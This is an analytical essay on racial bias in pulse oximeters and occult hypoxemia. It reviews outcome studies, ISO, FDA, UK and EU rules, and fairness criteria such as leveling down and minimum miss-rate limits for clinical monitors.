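*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr, Beech and colleagues, 2024) reviews 15 studies of occult hypoxemia, published up to January 2024 and covering 207,464 hospital patients. Parr and colleagues had moderate confidence that the condition is more common in Black patients, but judged the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions about whether its clinical effects differ by race. Only four studies had usable data on how it relates to outcomes, and those four differed in their definitions, methods and patients. All 15 studies took place in hospitals, so the review provides no evidence about people who use an oximeter at home.

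Parr and colleagues found that patients with occult hypoxemia fairly consistently fared worse than other patients. In one of the four studies, which covered 26,603 surgical and intensive-care patients, occult hypoxemia was associated with 36% higher odds of dying in intensive care and about three times the odds in surgical settings. Neither that study nor the 2023 study by Fawzy and colleagues found that the association varied significantly with race. The racial gap can still be harmful, because a group with more missed cases suffers more harm overall even if each missed case is equally harmful to patients of every race.

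Confounding is the harder problem. It occurs when something else affects both the oximeter's error and the patient's outcome. Poor circulation, for example, can make readings less reliable and be a sign that a patient is dying. Staff also take arterial samples more often from sicker patients, and how sick a patient must be to get the test may depend on race. In the records Wong and colleagues used, White patients had an arterial sample in 5.6% of hospital encounters and Black patients in 2.8%, although organ-failure scores were similar among those tested. Care can also be unequal for reasons unrelated to oximetry. If Black patients more often go to hospitals with too few staff, they may wait longer for treatment even when the oximeter is right.

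### Separating the oximeter from other causes

Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, try to isolate how much of a racial difference in treatment arises through oxygen measurements. They study invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube in the windpipe. Race could be linked to ventilation through other illnesses, other test results, staff behavior, or the oximeter.

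Let Y be the outcome, such as whether the patient receives ventilation. Z stands for age, sex and illnesses before admission, W for vital signs and laboratory results after admission, and V for the oxygen measurements. The method estimates the average outcome if everyone were Black, and subtracts an imagined average in which only V follows the pattern of White patients with the same W and Z. The imagined average is the sum, over all values of w, v and z, of

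E[Y | Black, w, v, z] × P(v | White, w, z) × P(w | Black, z) × P(z)

where E is an average. For example, suppose 30% of Black patients with certain test results have a low oxygen reading, compared with 35% of White patients with the same results. Staff ventilate 40% of Black patients with low readings and 10% of those with reassuring ones. The actual rate is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%. With the White patients' readings it would be 0.35 × 40% + 0.65 × 10% = 20.5%. The effect through oximetry is then −1.5 percentage points, which means that Black patients receive ventilation less often because of their readings.

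Zhang and colleagues applied the method to the eICU records and to MIMIC-IV, which comes from the Boston hospital that Gottlieb's team studied. Positive numbers mean more or longer ventilation for Black patients.

| | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in intensive care | 37,222 | 4,897 |
| Effect on the share of patients ventilated | −0.21 points | −0.46 points |
| Effect on the length of ventilation | +2.3 hours | +7.4 hours |

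The errors have a tiny effect on whether patients receive ventilation. The researchers suggest that clinicians may make up for misleading readings by using other information about the patient. They also show that leaving out W, as Gottlieb's analysis did, can exaggerate the effect or reverse its direction.

The method works only if no unmeasured factor affects both the oxygen measurements and the other test results. This is hard to believe in intensive care. Severe pneumonia lowers a patient's oxygen and speeds up breathing, and the scores for earlier illness don't fully capture how severe the pneumonia is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a factor would make their estimates inaccurate.

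V includes SaO2 as well as SpO2 and the difference between them. If Black and White patients with the same test results really had different oxygen levels, the method would count the consequences as part of the oximetry effect. The estimate therefore covers oxygen measurements as a whole, not only the device's error.

The reported precision is also doubtful. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on the eICU ventilation rate is only −0.23 to −0.19 points. But when the researchers tested the method on simulated patients modeled on the two datasets, with true effects of almost zero, its average errors were 0.3 and 0.4 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.4. The effects on ventilation rates could therefore be zero or several times larger than reported.

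Readings that are too high don't easily explain the longer ventilation, because they should encourage staff to take patients off the ventilator sooner. Late treatment could have left patients sicker by the time ventilation began, but the analysis can't test this, and it uses only oxygen measurements taken before ventilation started.

A small effect on ventilation is weak evidence about decisions that depend more directly on the reading. Before putting a tube in someone's windpipe, doctors consider how hard the patient is working to breathe, whether the patient is awake, and how much carbon dioxide is in the blood. A nurse adjusting the oxygen flow, or a patient at home following the NHS diary, may have little information besides the reading. Every patient in the study also had at least one arterial sample, so staff had a chance to discover the error. The results are least informative about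 patients who had no sample taken because their readings were reassuring.

### Errors near thresholds and errors that add up

One interpretation of the evidence is that errors matter mainly near treatment thresholds, where a reading slightly too high can keep a patient from getting a drug. The COVID-19 studies support this interpretation, as do the gaps in missed cases that Martin and colleagues found around the NHS thresholds.

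Alternatively, the effects of small errors may add up over a hospital stay. If staff keep adjusting a patient's oxygen until the display shows 94%, and the device always reads 1.5 points too high, the patient's true saturation stays at 92.5% throughout, even though no single decision looks wrong. The lower oxygen flows in Gottlieb's study fit this explanation.

Repeated readings are more likely to catch a low oxygen level if the device's error changes from one reading to the next. In the earlier example of a patient with an SaO2 of 90% and an alarm at 92%, the chance of a miss was 16% with an unbiased device and 31% with one that read a point too high. If the noise is independent at each reading, the chance of missing the patient three times in a row falls to 0.4% and 3%. If each patient's error stays the same all day, the chance remains 16% and 31%. Parr and colleagues point to evidence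 that errors vary considerably within the same patient, so repeated readings probably catch some of the missed cases, although they don't remove a constant shift.

The best evidence against a large cumulative effect on survival comes from UK-ROX, a randomized trial of oxygen targets in 16,434 ventilated patients. Walsh-Blackmore reports that 35.4% of patients died within 90 days when staff aimed for an SpO2 of 90%, compared with 34.9% when clinicians chose the target. Aiming lower had no clear effect on deaths. But even with this many patients, chance could move the difference by about 1.5 percentage points either way, or 15 deaths per 1,000, far more than the one or two per 1,000 estimated above. Staff in the trial also knew which saturation they were aiming for, whereas an oximeter that reads too high can leave a patient below the target without anyone noticing.

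The case for harm near thresholds is stronger because researchers have observed the delays in treatment, while the cumulative effect on organs and survival is plausible but unproven. A hospital needn't wait for proof of additional deaths before rejecting an oximeter. If trials have shown that a treatment works below a certain saturation, and the device makes one group less likely to receive it on time, the gap is unacceptable. The same gap is less serious where staff routinely confirm the reading in other ways before acting.

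### A study that could decide

A trial could put two oximeters on each patient, one of which tends to read higher than the other in dark skin, and choose at random which device's readings staff see. It would record both sets of readings, measure skin tone with a spectrophotometer, and take blood samples on a fixed schedule so that the displayed readings didn't affect when blood was tested. Staff would need to see dangerous blood results at once, which would reduce the harm from a misleading oximeter and lead the trial to underestimate it.

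If errors matter mainly near treatment thresholds, the choice of which reading to display should affect few patients other than those whose two readings fall on opposite sides of a threshold. If the effects of errors add up over time, patients should do worse the longer staff rely on the higher reading, even when both readings stay on the same side of every threshold.

Deaths would be a poor main outcome for a trial. If about 15% of patients die, a trial would need more than 400,000 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.2 deaths per 1,000. UK-ROX had 16,434 patients in total, even though, according to Critical Care Reviews, it kept the work manageable by using an existing registry and collecting outcomes through linked records. A more realistic trial would measure the time from a fall in SaO2 to treatment, the amount of oxygen given, and organ failure over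 the following days. Researchers could then estimate the effect on deaths by combining the delays with other trials' findings on the treatments.

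## What regulators and discrimination rules test

Regulators can't wait for a trial like that before deciding which oximeters companies may sell. They rely mainly on laboratory tests with healthy volunteers and judge the results by average error. US employment law has a different test, the four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of the group selected at the highest rate. If an employer hires 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.70, which is below four-fifths and which regulators are likely to question. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can also count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically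 significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few applicants.

According to National Law Review, the guidelines let an employer with a low ratio defend its hiring test by showing that the test is relevant to the job and that the business has a real need for it. The equivalent defense for a monitor would be to compare its alarms with blood samples. The earlier monitor that missed 10% of cases in both groups had a ratio of 0.70 because one group had more cases, and its operator could have shown that the alarms matched the patients' oxygen levels. But people seldom ask for a defense when the ratio is above 0.8. The "equal alarms" monitor had a ratio of 1, so it would have passed without any blood samples, even though it missed four times as many cases in one group as in the other.

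The result also depends on what counts as being selected. If an alarm goes off for 8% of light-skinned patients and 6% of dark-skinned ones, the ratio of alarm rates is 0.75, which fails. If being selected means having no alarm, the rates are 92% and 94%, and their ratio of 0.98 passes. Since an alarm brings help, it makes sense to count alarms. But a hospital that used the same readings to decide who could go home would be selecting the patients without an alarm, and for a rare condition the ratio of those rates is nearly always close to 1.

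The rule's legal future is uncertain. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), one of the four agencies, plans to rescind the parts of the guidelines that interpret the law. According to National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC says the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The change would also leave in place Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute on which the guidelines are based. The guidelines were never ordinary binding rules, because Title VII lets the EEOC issue such rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

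The guidelines don't cover medical devices. Fairness researchers borrowed the ratio as a convenient cut-off, as the AIF360 demonstration did. The medical audits described earlier reported demographic parity only alongside other measures, and the FDA's proposed pass criteria for oximeters don't include a selection-rate ratio.

### The international standard for oximeters

Manufacturers test oximeters against a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Martin and colleagues point out that the 2017 edition required measurements from only ten people, had no requirement on skin tone and judged performance by ARMS alone, with a limit of 4%. An oximeter exactly at that limit, with no bias and normally distributed errors, would read above 92% about one time in six when the true saturation was 88%.

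ISO published a new edition on April 10, 2026. The main changes ISO lists include more participants, a lower ARMS limit and a requirement that people across the range of skin pigmentation contribute equally to the results. Manufacturers must also determine "differential bias", which measures how much a participant's average error depends on a factor such as skin pigmentation.

One way to calculate differential bias is to average each participant's errors, plot the averages against ITA and fit a straight line. If the line passes through +0.2 points at an ITA of 50° and +1.6 points at −50°, the differential bias is 1.4 points over 100°. This is much closer to a fairness test than ARMS is, because it compares errors across skin tones directly and keeps their sign. However, it still compares averages and doesn't count missed cases.

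ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or regulator requires them. According to Martin and colleagues, the UK medicines regulator doesn't approve devices directly, and it expects but doesn't require oximeters to comply with the standard.

### The FDA's draft guidance

In 2025 the FDA proposed a new test in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, a draft that would replace its 2013 guidance. The anesthesiologist Michael Lipnick and colleagues compared the two documents in a *JAMA* article, which Medical Brief republished as *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*.

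| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| Participants with dark skin | Two, or 15% if that is more | At least 25%, supplying at least 30% of the data |
| Method of judging skin tone | None defined | Monk scale on the forehead, and ITA where the sensor sits |
| ARMS | Up to 3% (3.5% for some sensors) | Below 3%, including the 95% confidence interval |
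| Difference in bias between skin tones | No limit | Below 3.5 points at an SaO2 of 70–85%, and below 1.5 points at 85–100% |

The old requirement for volunteers with dark skin was weak partly because researchers could judge skin color by eye. In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, the volunteers for all 11 devices met the 15% requirement when the researchers used a visual scale, but the volunteers for nine of the devices did not when the researchers used the individual typology angle (ITA).

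The draft has two tests for whether error differs by skin tone. The manufacturer compares the average error in the light and dark Monk scale groups, and estimates how much the error changes over 100° of ITA. Both differences must be below the limits.

The confidence interval makes the ARMS limit stricter than it looks. In FDA's *Anesthesiology and Respiratory Therapy Devices Panel Meeting* (2024), an FDA statistician explained that a device would need a true ARMS of about 2.5%, or perhaps as low as 2.1%, to have an 80% chance of passing. At that stage the FDA was proposing only 24 participants. The statistician also said that a study could examine how well SpO2 detects hypoxemia, which would have added miss rates to the assessment. According to Lipnick and colleagues, however, the later draft's three acceptance criteria cover only ARMS and the two differences in bias.

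### What a 1.5-point limit allows

Martin and colleagues object that a difference of up to 1.5 points is too large. On the five home oximeters in EXAKT, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for dark skin than for light skin, and those differences came with large gaps in miss rates. The two skin tones were 90° apart in ITA. If the error changes steadily with ITA, the differences over 100° would be about 0.7 to 1.7 points, so most of the five devices might pass this part of the FDA's test.

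The table illustrates the problem with a hypothetical device. Its readings have a spread of 2 points and no bias in light skin, and its alarm goes off at a reading of 92% or less. The results are for people with dark skin and a true saturation of 90%.

| Bias in dark skin | ARMS in dark skin | Miss rate in dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 16% |
| +0.4 | 2.04 | 21% |
| +1.0 | 2.24 | 31% |
| +1.4 | 2.44 | 38% |

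All four versions are within the FDA's limits on ARMS and bias, but the last one misses more than twice as many cases in dark skin as in light skin. To keep the gap in miss rates to about five percentage points in this example, the limit on the difference in bias would have to be about 0.4 points.

The 3.5-point limit for lower saturations can do more or less harm than this, depending on where the alarm is set. Suppose the same device reads 3.4 points too high in dark skin when the true saturation is 84%. An alarm set at 88% would miss 38% of patients with dark skin and 2% of patients with light skin. An alarm set at 92% would miss about 1% of patients with dark skin, because 84% is so far below the threshold.

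A straight line can also understate a bias concentrated in the darkest skin. Suppose a manufacturer tests equal numbers of people with ITAs of 50°, 25°, 0°, −25° and −50°. The device has no bias in the first four groups and reads 1.8 points too high in the last. A straight line fitted to these results gives a difference of 1.44 points over 100°, just inside the limit. Comparing groups might not help either. If the dark group combined the people at −25° and −50°, its average error would be only 0.9 points.

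A device can have the same bias in every group and still miss many people with low oxygen. One that reads 1.5 points too high in everyone, with a spread of 1.8 points, has an ARMS of 2.3%. With an alarm at 92%, it misses 39% of people at an SaO2 of 90%, whatever their skin tone. Lipnick and colleagues warn that users may not realize a device with a passing ARMS of 2.3% can still make clinically relevant errors.

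A stricter limit on bias would help, but it can't replace a limit on miss rates, because the spread of the errors also affects how many cases are missed. To set a miss-rate limit, regulators would have to choose an alarm level and a range of saturations, since the rate depends on both. For a home oximeter, they could use the thresholds in patients' instructions.

### Different rules, different verdicts

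*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* shows how much the choice of rule matters. The researchers tested 34 oximeters on healthy adults and applied four sets of criteria to the results from groups of 24 people. The two newer sets are the versions the researchers expected when they designed the study.

| Criteria | Devices that passed |
|---|---|
| ISO, 2017 (ARMS of 4% or less) | 28 of 34 |
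| FDA, 2013 (ARMS of 3% or less) | 22 of 34 |
| Expected ISO criteria (ARMS and differential bias) | 21 of 34 |
| Expected FDA criteria | 1 of 34 |

These results don't show that 33 of the devices are unfair. More of them passed when the groups were larger, and 18 could pass or fail depending on which participants the researchers included. If a quarter of a 24-person group have dark skin, that is only six people. If individuals' average errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, comparing six people with dark skin to six with light skin gives a margin of error of about 1.7 points. If a manufacturer had to show with 95% confidence that the difference was below 1.5 points, even a device with no difference would usually fail. With 38 people in each group, about a quarter of 150, the margin would be about 0.7 points.

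That is a good argument for larger studies, but few laboratories can do this kind of testing, and Lipnick and colleagues expect that only one or two manufacturers could complete studies of 150 people soon. They worry that others might leave the market or raise their prices, leaving some patients without an oximeter. They would allow smaller studies when a manufacturer can justify them, for example through a design that adjusts the number of participants as results come in. This seems reasonable if the manufacturer fixes the rule for stopping in advance, because a device with consistent errors needs fewer people to show that it works.

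They also think the draft still depends too much on judging skin by eye. The Monk scale alone determines who belongs in the dark group, and only about half of that group must have an ITA below −50°. A study could therefore satisfy the guidance even if only 12.5% of its participants, or about 19 out of 150, had skin that measured as dark.

The conditions of the test may matter even more. Manufacturers often warm volunteers' hands to improve blood flow, which strengthens the signal. Poor blood flow worsens the effect of skin tone, so warming could hide a difference that would appear in patients. The FDA would ask manufacturers to report the range of pulse strength among their volunteers but would not ban warming. Lipnick and colleagues call this a major missed opportunity. They accept that trials in patients are difficult, partly because stable hypoxemia is rare in well-equipped hospitals,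 and suggest making laboratory conditions more like clinical ones instead.

### What the label would mean

A manufacturer whose device meets the FDA's criteria could state on the package that the device has been shown to "perform comparably across groups of individuals with a wide variety of skin tones". This would mean only that the differences in average error were below the limits, though buyers may think the device is equally likely to detect low oxygen in everyone. The FDA also plans a public list of devices that meet the criteria, and expects to review a new label within about 30 days if the device hasn't changed.

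The guidance would not cover oximeters sold for general wellness, sport or aviation, which the FDA doesn't review before they go on sale. Many oximeters that people buy for themselves are in this category. The distinction is hard to maintain when a wellness sensor supplies data to medical software. For one example, software that notifies users of a sleep apnea event, the FDA says only that the guidance "may be informative" for evaluating the oximeter.

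The guidance is still a draft. Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (October 2, 2026) that finalizing it was among the agency's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which it will complete only if resources permit. Even the final version will consist of recommendations that the FDA can't legally enforce, although Lipnick and colleagues note that companies that ignore it may be open to liability.

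Companies are already promoting new oximeters for their performance across skin tones. In June 2026, Medtronic announced that the FDA had cleared its Nellcor system with a new processor, Nell-EQ, which the company designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. Medtronic says its clinical studies included people across the full range of skin tones, but this doesn't show how many cases of hypoxemia the device missed in each group. FDA clearance doesn't settle the question either, because a manufacturer obtains it by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A hospital considering the device should ask how much its bias at low saturations differs between skin tones and what its miss rate is for each.

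### The UK's review of medical devices

After concerns about oximeters during the pandemic, the British government commissioned an independent review of bias in medical devices, led by the public health researcher Margaret Whitehead. Its summary, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Equity in medical devices*, sets out three principles for devices in the National Health Service. Devices should be available in proportion to need, help staff select patients according to need and risk, and work to the same high standard for all relevant groups. If differences between groups are unavoidable, someone must understand them and reduce their effects, for instance by changing the device's calibration.

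The second principle conflicts with demographic parity whenever groups have different needs. The third is closest to equal error rates at the same SaO2, but the reviewers don't say how to measure whether a device works equally well, so a manufacturer could cite equal ARMS.

Whitehead's panel is skeptical of fairness metrics for AI that aim for "equality rather than equity". That criticism is fair for equal selection rates but less convincing for equal miss rates among equally ill patients, which give people with the same need the same chance of detection. The panel also criticizes corrections for race that rest on mistaken assumptions about racial differences, but it favors calibrating optical devices by skin tone. These positions are consistent because race is a poor guide to how much melanin a person's skin has.

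The panel found no studies showing that oximeter bias had affected care in the NHS, but considered the potential for harm clear. It advised against restricting the use of oximeters in patients with darker skin. It called for guidance for patients and staff on the devices already in use, stricter international standards for new models and, eventually, devices that work equally well across skin tones.

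### Health discrimination law and the EU AI Act

Some laws apply to the hospital that uses a tool, not just the company that makes it. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The rule covers "patient care decision support tools", which include both AI models and paper flowcharts. Health providers had until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

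This approach suits a risk score that adds or subtracts points for race, but not oximetry. An oximeter doesn't use race as an input, and its readings are wrong partly because it doesn't adjust for skin color. A search for tools that use race could therefore miss an early-warning score that relies on SpO2, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. The same search would find Karli and Unluturk's correction model, which uses race to make readings more accurate. The rule sets no limit on miss rates or any other measure, so each hospital has to decide what counts as a reasonable effort.

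The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the developer more directly. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale. Developers of high-risk systems must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and must check the data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. They must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. As adopted, the Act would apply these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest.

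The Act doesn't specify which measure of accuracy to use or how much it may differ between groups, so a developer could report equal accuracy for light and dark skin and leave out the miss rates. The duties concerning data may be more useful, because the duty to look for errors could lead a company to check labels that come from an oximeter against blood samples. Recruiting equal numbers of people from every skin-tone group doesn't correct those labels if the oximeter is biased.

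## Choosing criteria for a clinical use: minimum standards, weights and sample sizes

Because the laws don't say which measure of fairness to use, hospitals and developers have to choose one. Most of the obvious candidates require some quantity, such as the selection rate, accuracy or miss rate, to be equal across groups. A weakness of all these equality requirements is that a developer can satisfy them by making the better-served group worse off.

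### Equality by making one group worse off

Suppose a monitor misses 10 of 100 cases of hypoxemia in light-skinned patients and 40 of 100 in dark-skinned ones. Silencing 30 correct alarms for light-skinned patients would make both miss rates 40%. The monitor would then satisfy equal opportunity, but nobody would be better off.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this leveling down and explain how it can happen without anyone intending it. A parity rule requires two numbers to match but doesn't specify what they should be. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the rule, and accuracy falls least when the model changes decisions about patients in both groups whose condition is uncertain.

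In this invented example, a monitor catches 90 of 100 cases in group A and 60 of 100 in group B. The developer wants the two detection rates to match and can make three changes.

| Change | Correct alarms | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 45 more patients in group B, each with a 40% risk | +18 | +27 | +9 |
| Flag 60 more patients in group B, each with a 20% risk | +12 | +48 | +36 |
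| Silence the alarm for 20 patients in group A, each with a 60% risk | −12 | −8 | +4 |

Flagging the 45 patients brings group B up to 78 cases. The developer can close the remaining gap of 12 by raising group B to 90, which adds 36 mistakes, or by lowering group A to 78, which adds four. Anyone trying to preserve accuracy will therefore lower group A.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AIF360, on income and credit data and found that the tools reached parity partly by helping one group and partly by making the other worse off. They also cite a study of image classifiers in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in detection by lowering average detection in every group. Developers can easily overlook these losses because they often report only the size of the gap.

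The British review of medical devices led by Margaret Whitehead makes the same objection. In a passage quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, its panel warns that equalizing performance can mean that "fairness is achieved by making every group worse off". The panel wants the health of worse-off groups to move closer to that of better-off ones.

Leveling down is sometimes defensible. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a college that cannot afford to spend as much on women's teams as it has long spent on men's, and so has to cut the men's budget. Detecting hypoxemia is different, because missing it in a light-skinned patient does not help a dark-skinned one. The two groups compete only when there are too few staff to answer all the alarms.

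### A model in which equal accuracy harms both groups

Equal accuracy can also backfire through the incentives of companies and doctors. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, analyze a mathematical model in which a company sells an AI tool that recommends one of two treatments. The company chooses the tool's accuracy for an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Improving accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group because there is less data on it. A doctor decides whether to consult the tool for each patient. Each use earns the company a fee and the doctor a payment, while the patient bears some expense or discomfort.

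If the law requires equal accuracy, the company chooses a level between the two it would otherwise have chosen for the two groups. Improving accuracy for the disadvantaged group is expensive, so the company equalizes mainly by reducing accuracy for the advantaged group. The disadvantaged group gets a somewhat better tool, but doctors then use it on more patients in that group, including some for whom it isn't worth the cost.

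The table shows the model's results for invented numbers. The groups are the same size, accuracy costs twice as much to improve in the disadvantaged group, and doctors face no legal liability. The right treatment is worth 100 to a patient, and each use of the tool costs the patient 20. When deciding whether to use the tool, the doctor treats their own payment as offsetting 16 of that cost, so they use it whenever its expected health benefit is more than 4.

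| | Advantaged, before | Advantaged, after | Disadvantaged, before | Disadvantaged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 65% | 70% |
| Share of patients on whom the doctor uses the tool | 52% | 32% | 22% | 32% |
| Average health benefit per use | 17 | 12 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Average net loss per use | 3 | 8 | 10.5 | 8 |
| Average net loss per patient in the group | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

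Both groups end up worse off. In the disadvantaged group each use does less harm than before, but there are many more uses.

However, the tool was already bad for disadvantaged patients before the mandate. Even when the doctor had no idea which treatment was right, the tool raised the chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 65%, a benefit of 15 at a cost of 20. Without liability, the formulas imply that equal accuracy can harm the disadvantaged group only when the tool's greatest possible benefit to them is less than its cost, as it is here. The better remedy would be to stop paying doctors to use it on these patients. Luan and colleagues also note that if using the tool leaves doctors worse off, the mandate helps the disadvantaged group and harms only the advantaged one.

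A pulse oximeter reading costs the patient almost nothing, so overuse is a more serious concern for AI tools with a charge for each use. The model assumes that the tool has a single accuracy figure for each group and that both kinds of mistake are equally likely, so it can't show what a limit on miss rates would do. More generally, the model shows that a company told to equalize accuracy may do so mostly by lowering accuracy for one group.

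### Minimum standards and worst-group criteria

Several criteria avoid rewarding a developer for making a group worse off. The simplest is a minimum sensitivity, which is the same as a maximum miss rate M:

m(g) ≤ M for every group g

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose such limits, which they call minimum rate constraints. Missing more cases in one group never helps a monitor meet the limit for another.

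The drawback is usually more false alarms. For example, an oximeter's readings might have a spread of 2 points, with no bias in light skin and a bias of +1 point in dark skin. A hospital might want the device to miss at most 16% of patients with an SaO2 of 90%.

| | Light skin, alarm at 92% | Dark skin, alarm at 92% | Light skin, alarm at 93% | Dark skin, alarm at 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate at an SaO2 of 90% | 16% | 31% | 7% | 16% |
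| False alarm rate at an SaO2 of 96% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 6.7% | 2.3% |

Raising the alarm level to 93% for everyone meets the standard. The miss rates are still unequal, so the monitor fails equal opportunity, but it misses fewer patients in both groups. Most of the additional false alarms occur in light-skinned patients. Raising the level only for dark-skinned patients would spare light-skinned patients these alarms, but staff would have to know each patient's skin tone.

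A monitor whose alarm sounded constantly would meet any minimum sensitivity, so the standard also needs a limit on false alarms. If no alarm level meets both requirements, the hospital needs a better device.

Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, study a more general criterion called bounded group loss. A loss is a number that says how bad an error is, and its average must stay below a limit ζ in every group:

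average loss in group g ≤ ζ for every group g

The developer then minimizes the average loss over everyone, subject to that limit. If the loss is the squared error of an oximeter reading, a limit of 9 means that ARMS can't exceed 3% in any group. Squared error shares the weaknesses of ARMS, so a loss that counts missed cases and false alarms would suit an alarm better. If no model can meet the limit for some group, Agarwal and colleagues recommend collecting more data on that group or finding more informative inputs for it.

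Minimax fairness chooses the model with the lowest error for its worst-served group, without setting a limit in advance. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) points out that no group does worse under this model than under one that equalizes errors. For example, if a model has an error of 30% for every group, the minimax model has an error of at most 30% for its worst-served group, and therefore for every other group.

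The next table compares the miss rates of four invented monitors. Each group has the same number of cases, and the false alarm rates are all the same.

| Monitor | Light skin | Medium skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| X | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Y | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Z | 20% | 20% | 30% |

Equal opportunity would select X, although Y and Z are at least as good for every group and better for two of them. Minimax ranks X, Y and Z equally because the worst miss rate is 30% in each. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by minimizing the second-highest error, then the third, and so on, which selects Z. A hospital that set a maximum miss rate of 30% and then looked for the fewest missed cases overall would select Y.

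Monitor Z's miss rate is 10 percentage points lower than W's in dark skin, but 10 points higher in light skin and 5 points higher in medium skin. A worst-group (minimax) rule can therefore leave the other groups worse off, and it would accept a large loss for all of them in return for a tiny gain for the worst-served group. For a medical monitor, a maximum miss rate is easier to defend because people can discuss in advance what level is safe. Minimax is more useful when no available device meets that standard and a hospital has to pick the least bad.

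### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

Choosing an alarm level means deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case. If a missed case is w times as bad as a false alarm, the harm in a group is

harm = w × missed cases + false alarms

The earlier "both equal" monitor had the same selection rate and the same accuracy in both groups. Per 1,000 patients, it missed 10 cases and gave 30 false alarms in group A, and missed 40 cases and gave no false alarms in group B. With a weight of 10 for each missed case and 1 for each false alarm, the harm is 130 in group A and 400 in group B. With a weight of 1 for both errors, the harm is 40 in each group. Accuracy also weights the two errors equally, so comparing it did not reveal the difference.

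Weighting also changes the leveling-down example. If a missed case counts ten times as much as a false alarm, silencing the alarm for 20 patients in group A increases the harm by 112, because 12 more missed cases add 120 and 8 fewer false alarms subtract 8. Flagging 60 more patients in group B reduces the harm by 72. A developer who minimized harm instead of the number of mistakes would therefore flag more patients in group B and leave group A unchanged.

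Medical statisticians often use a related figure called net benefit:

net benefit = (cases caught − false alarms ÷ w) ÷ number of patients

With the same weight of 10, net benefit is (90 − 3) ÷ 1,000, or 0.087, in group A and 120 ÷ 1,000, or 0.120, in group B. Group B has both the higher net benefit and the greater harm. It had 160 cases to group A's 100, so there were more for the monitor to catch and more to miss. Within one group, net benefit and harm always rank monitors in the same order, but neither is suitable for comparing groups with different base rates.

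The effect of the base rate is clear from the formula for harm per patient, where p is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate:

harm per patient = w × p × m + (1 − p) × f

If group B had group A's error rates (a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of one in thirty), its harm would be 160 + 28, or 188. So 58 points of the 270-point difference between the groups come from group B having more sick patients, and the other 212 come from the monitor's worse performance in group B. Requiring equal harm would penalize a monitor for being used on a sicker group. An auditor can avoid this by calculating both groups' harm at the same base rate.

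Choosing the weight requires judgement. Mittelstadt and colleagues say that the acceptable trade-off between detection and accuracy is a subjective decision, and Roy and colleagues leave it to the institution that uses the model. A manufacturer shouldn't set the weight alone, because it could pick one that makes its device look better. Clinicians know what usually follows a missed case or a false alarm, but patients live with the consequences. Those consequences also depend on the use, since a false alarm that sends someone to hospital at night is worse than one that makes a nurse repeat a reading. The hospital should therefore set the weight for each use, with clinicians and with patients from the affected groups, before anyone sees the results.

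People choosing a monitor may not need to agree on exactly how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. Suppose one monitor misses 10 cases and gives 150 false alarms, and another misses 20 and gives 30. The first does less harm if a missed case is worse than 12 false alarms, so people who would set the figure at 15, 20 or 50 can all agree to buy it.

### Matching the criterion to the use

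A device can have several uses, and each needs its own test.

| Use | Main requirement | Also check |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic alarm | A maximum miss rate in every group among patients with the same SaO2 | False alarms in each group |
| Displayed reading | The same reading implies the same risk for patients who were equally likely to have hypoxemia beforehand | The range of readings where the difference is largest |
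| Triage score | A maximum miss rate in every group, given the number of patients staff can see | Whether equally ill patients get similar scores |
| Allocation of a scarce treatment | An equal chance of treatment for patients with equal need and equal expected benefit | Whether the measurement of need is biased |

When the output is a displayed reading, an average over all readings can hide a serious problem. In the Michigan study of children, the overall figures hid a large gap at readings of 92–96%. To catch such problems, Roy and colleagues report the largest calibration error in any range of scores as well as the average.

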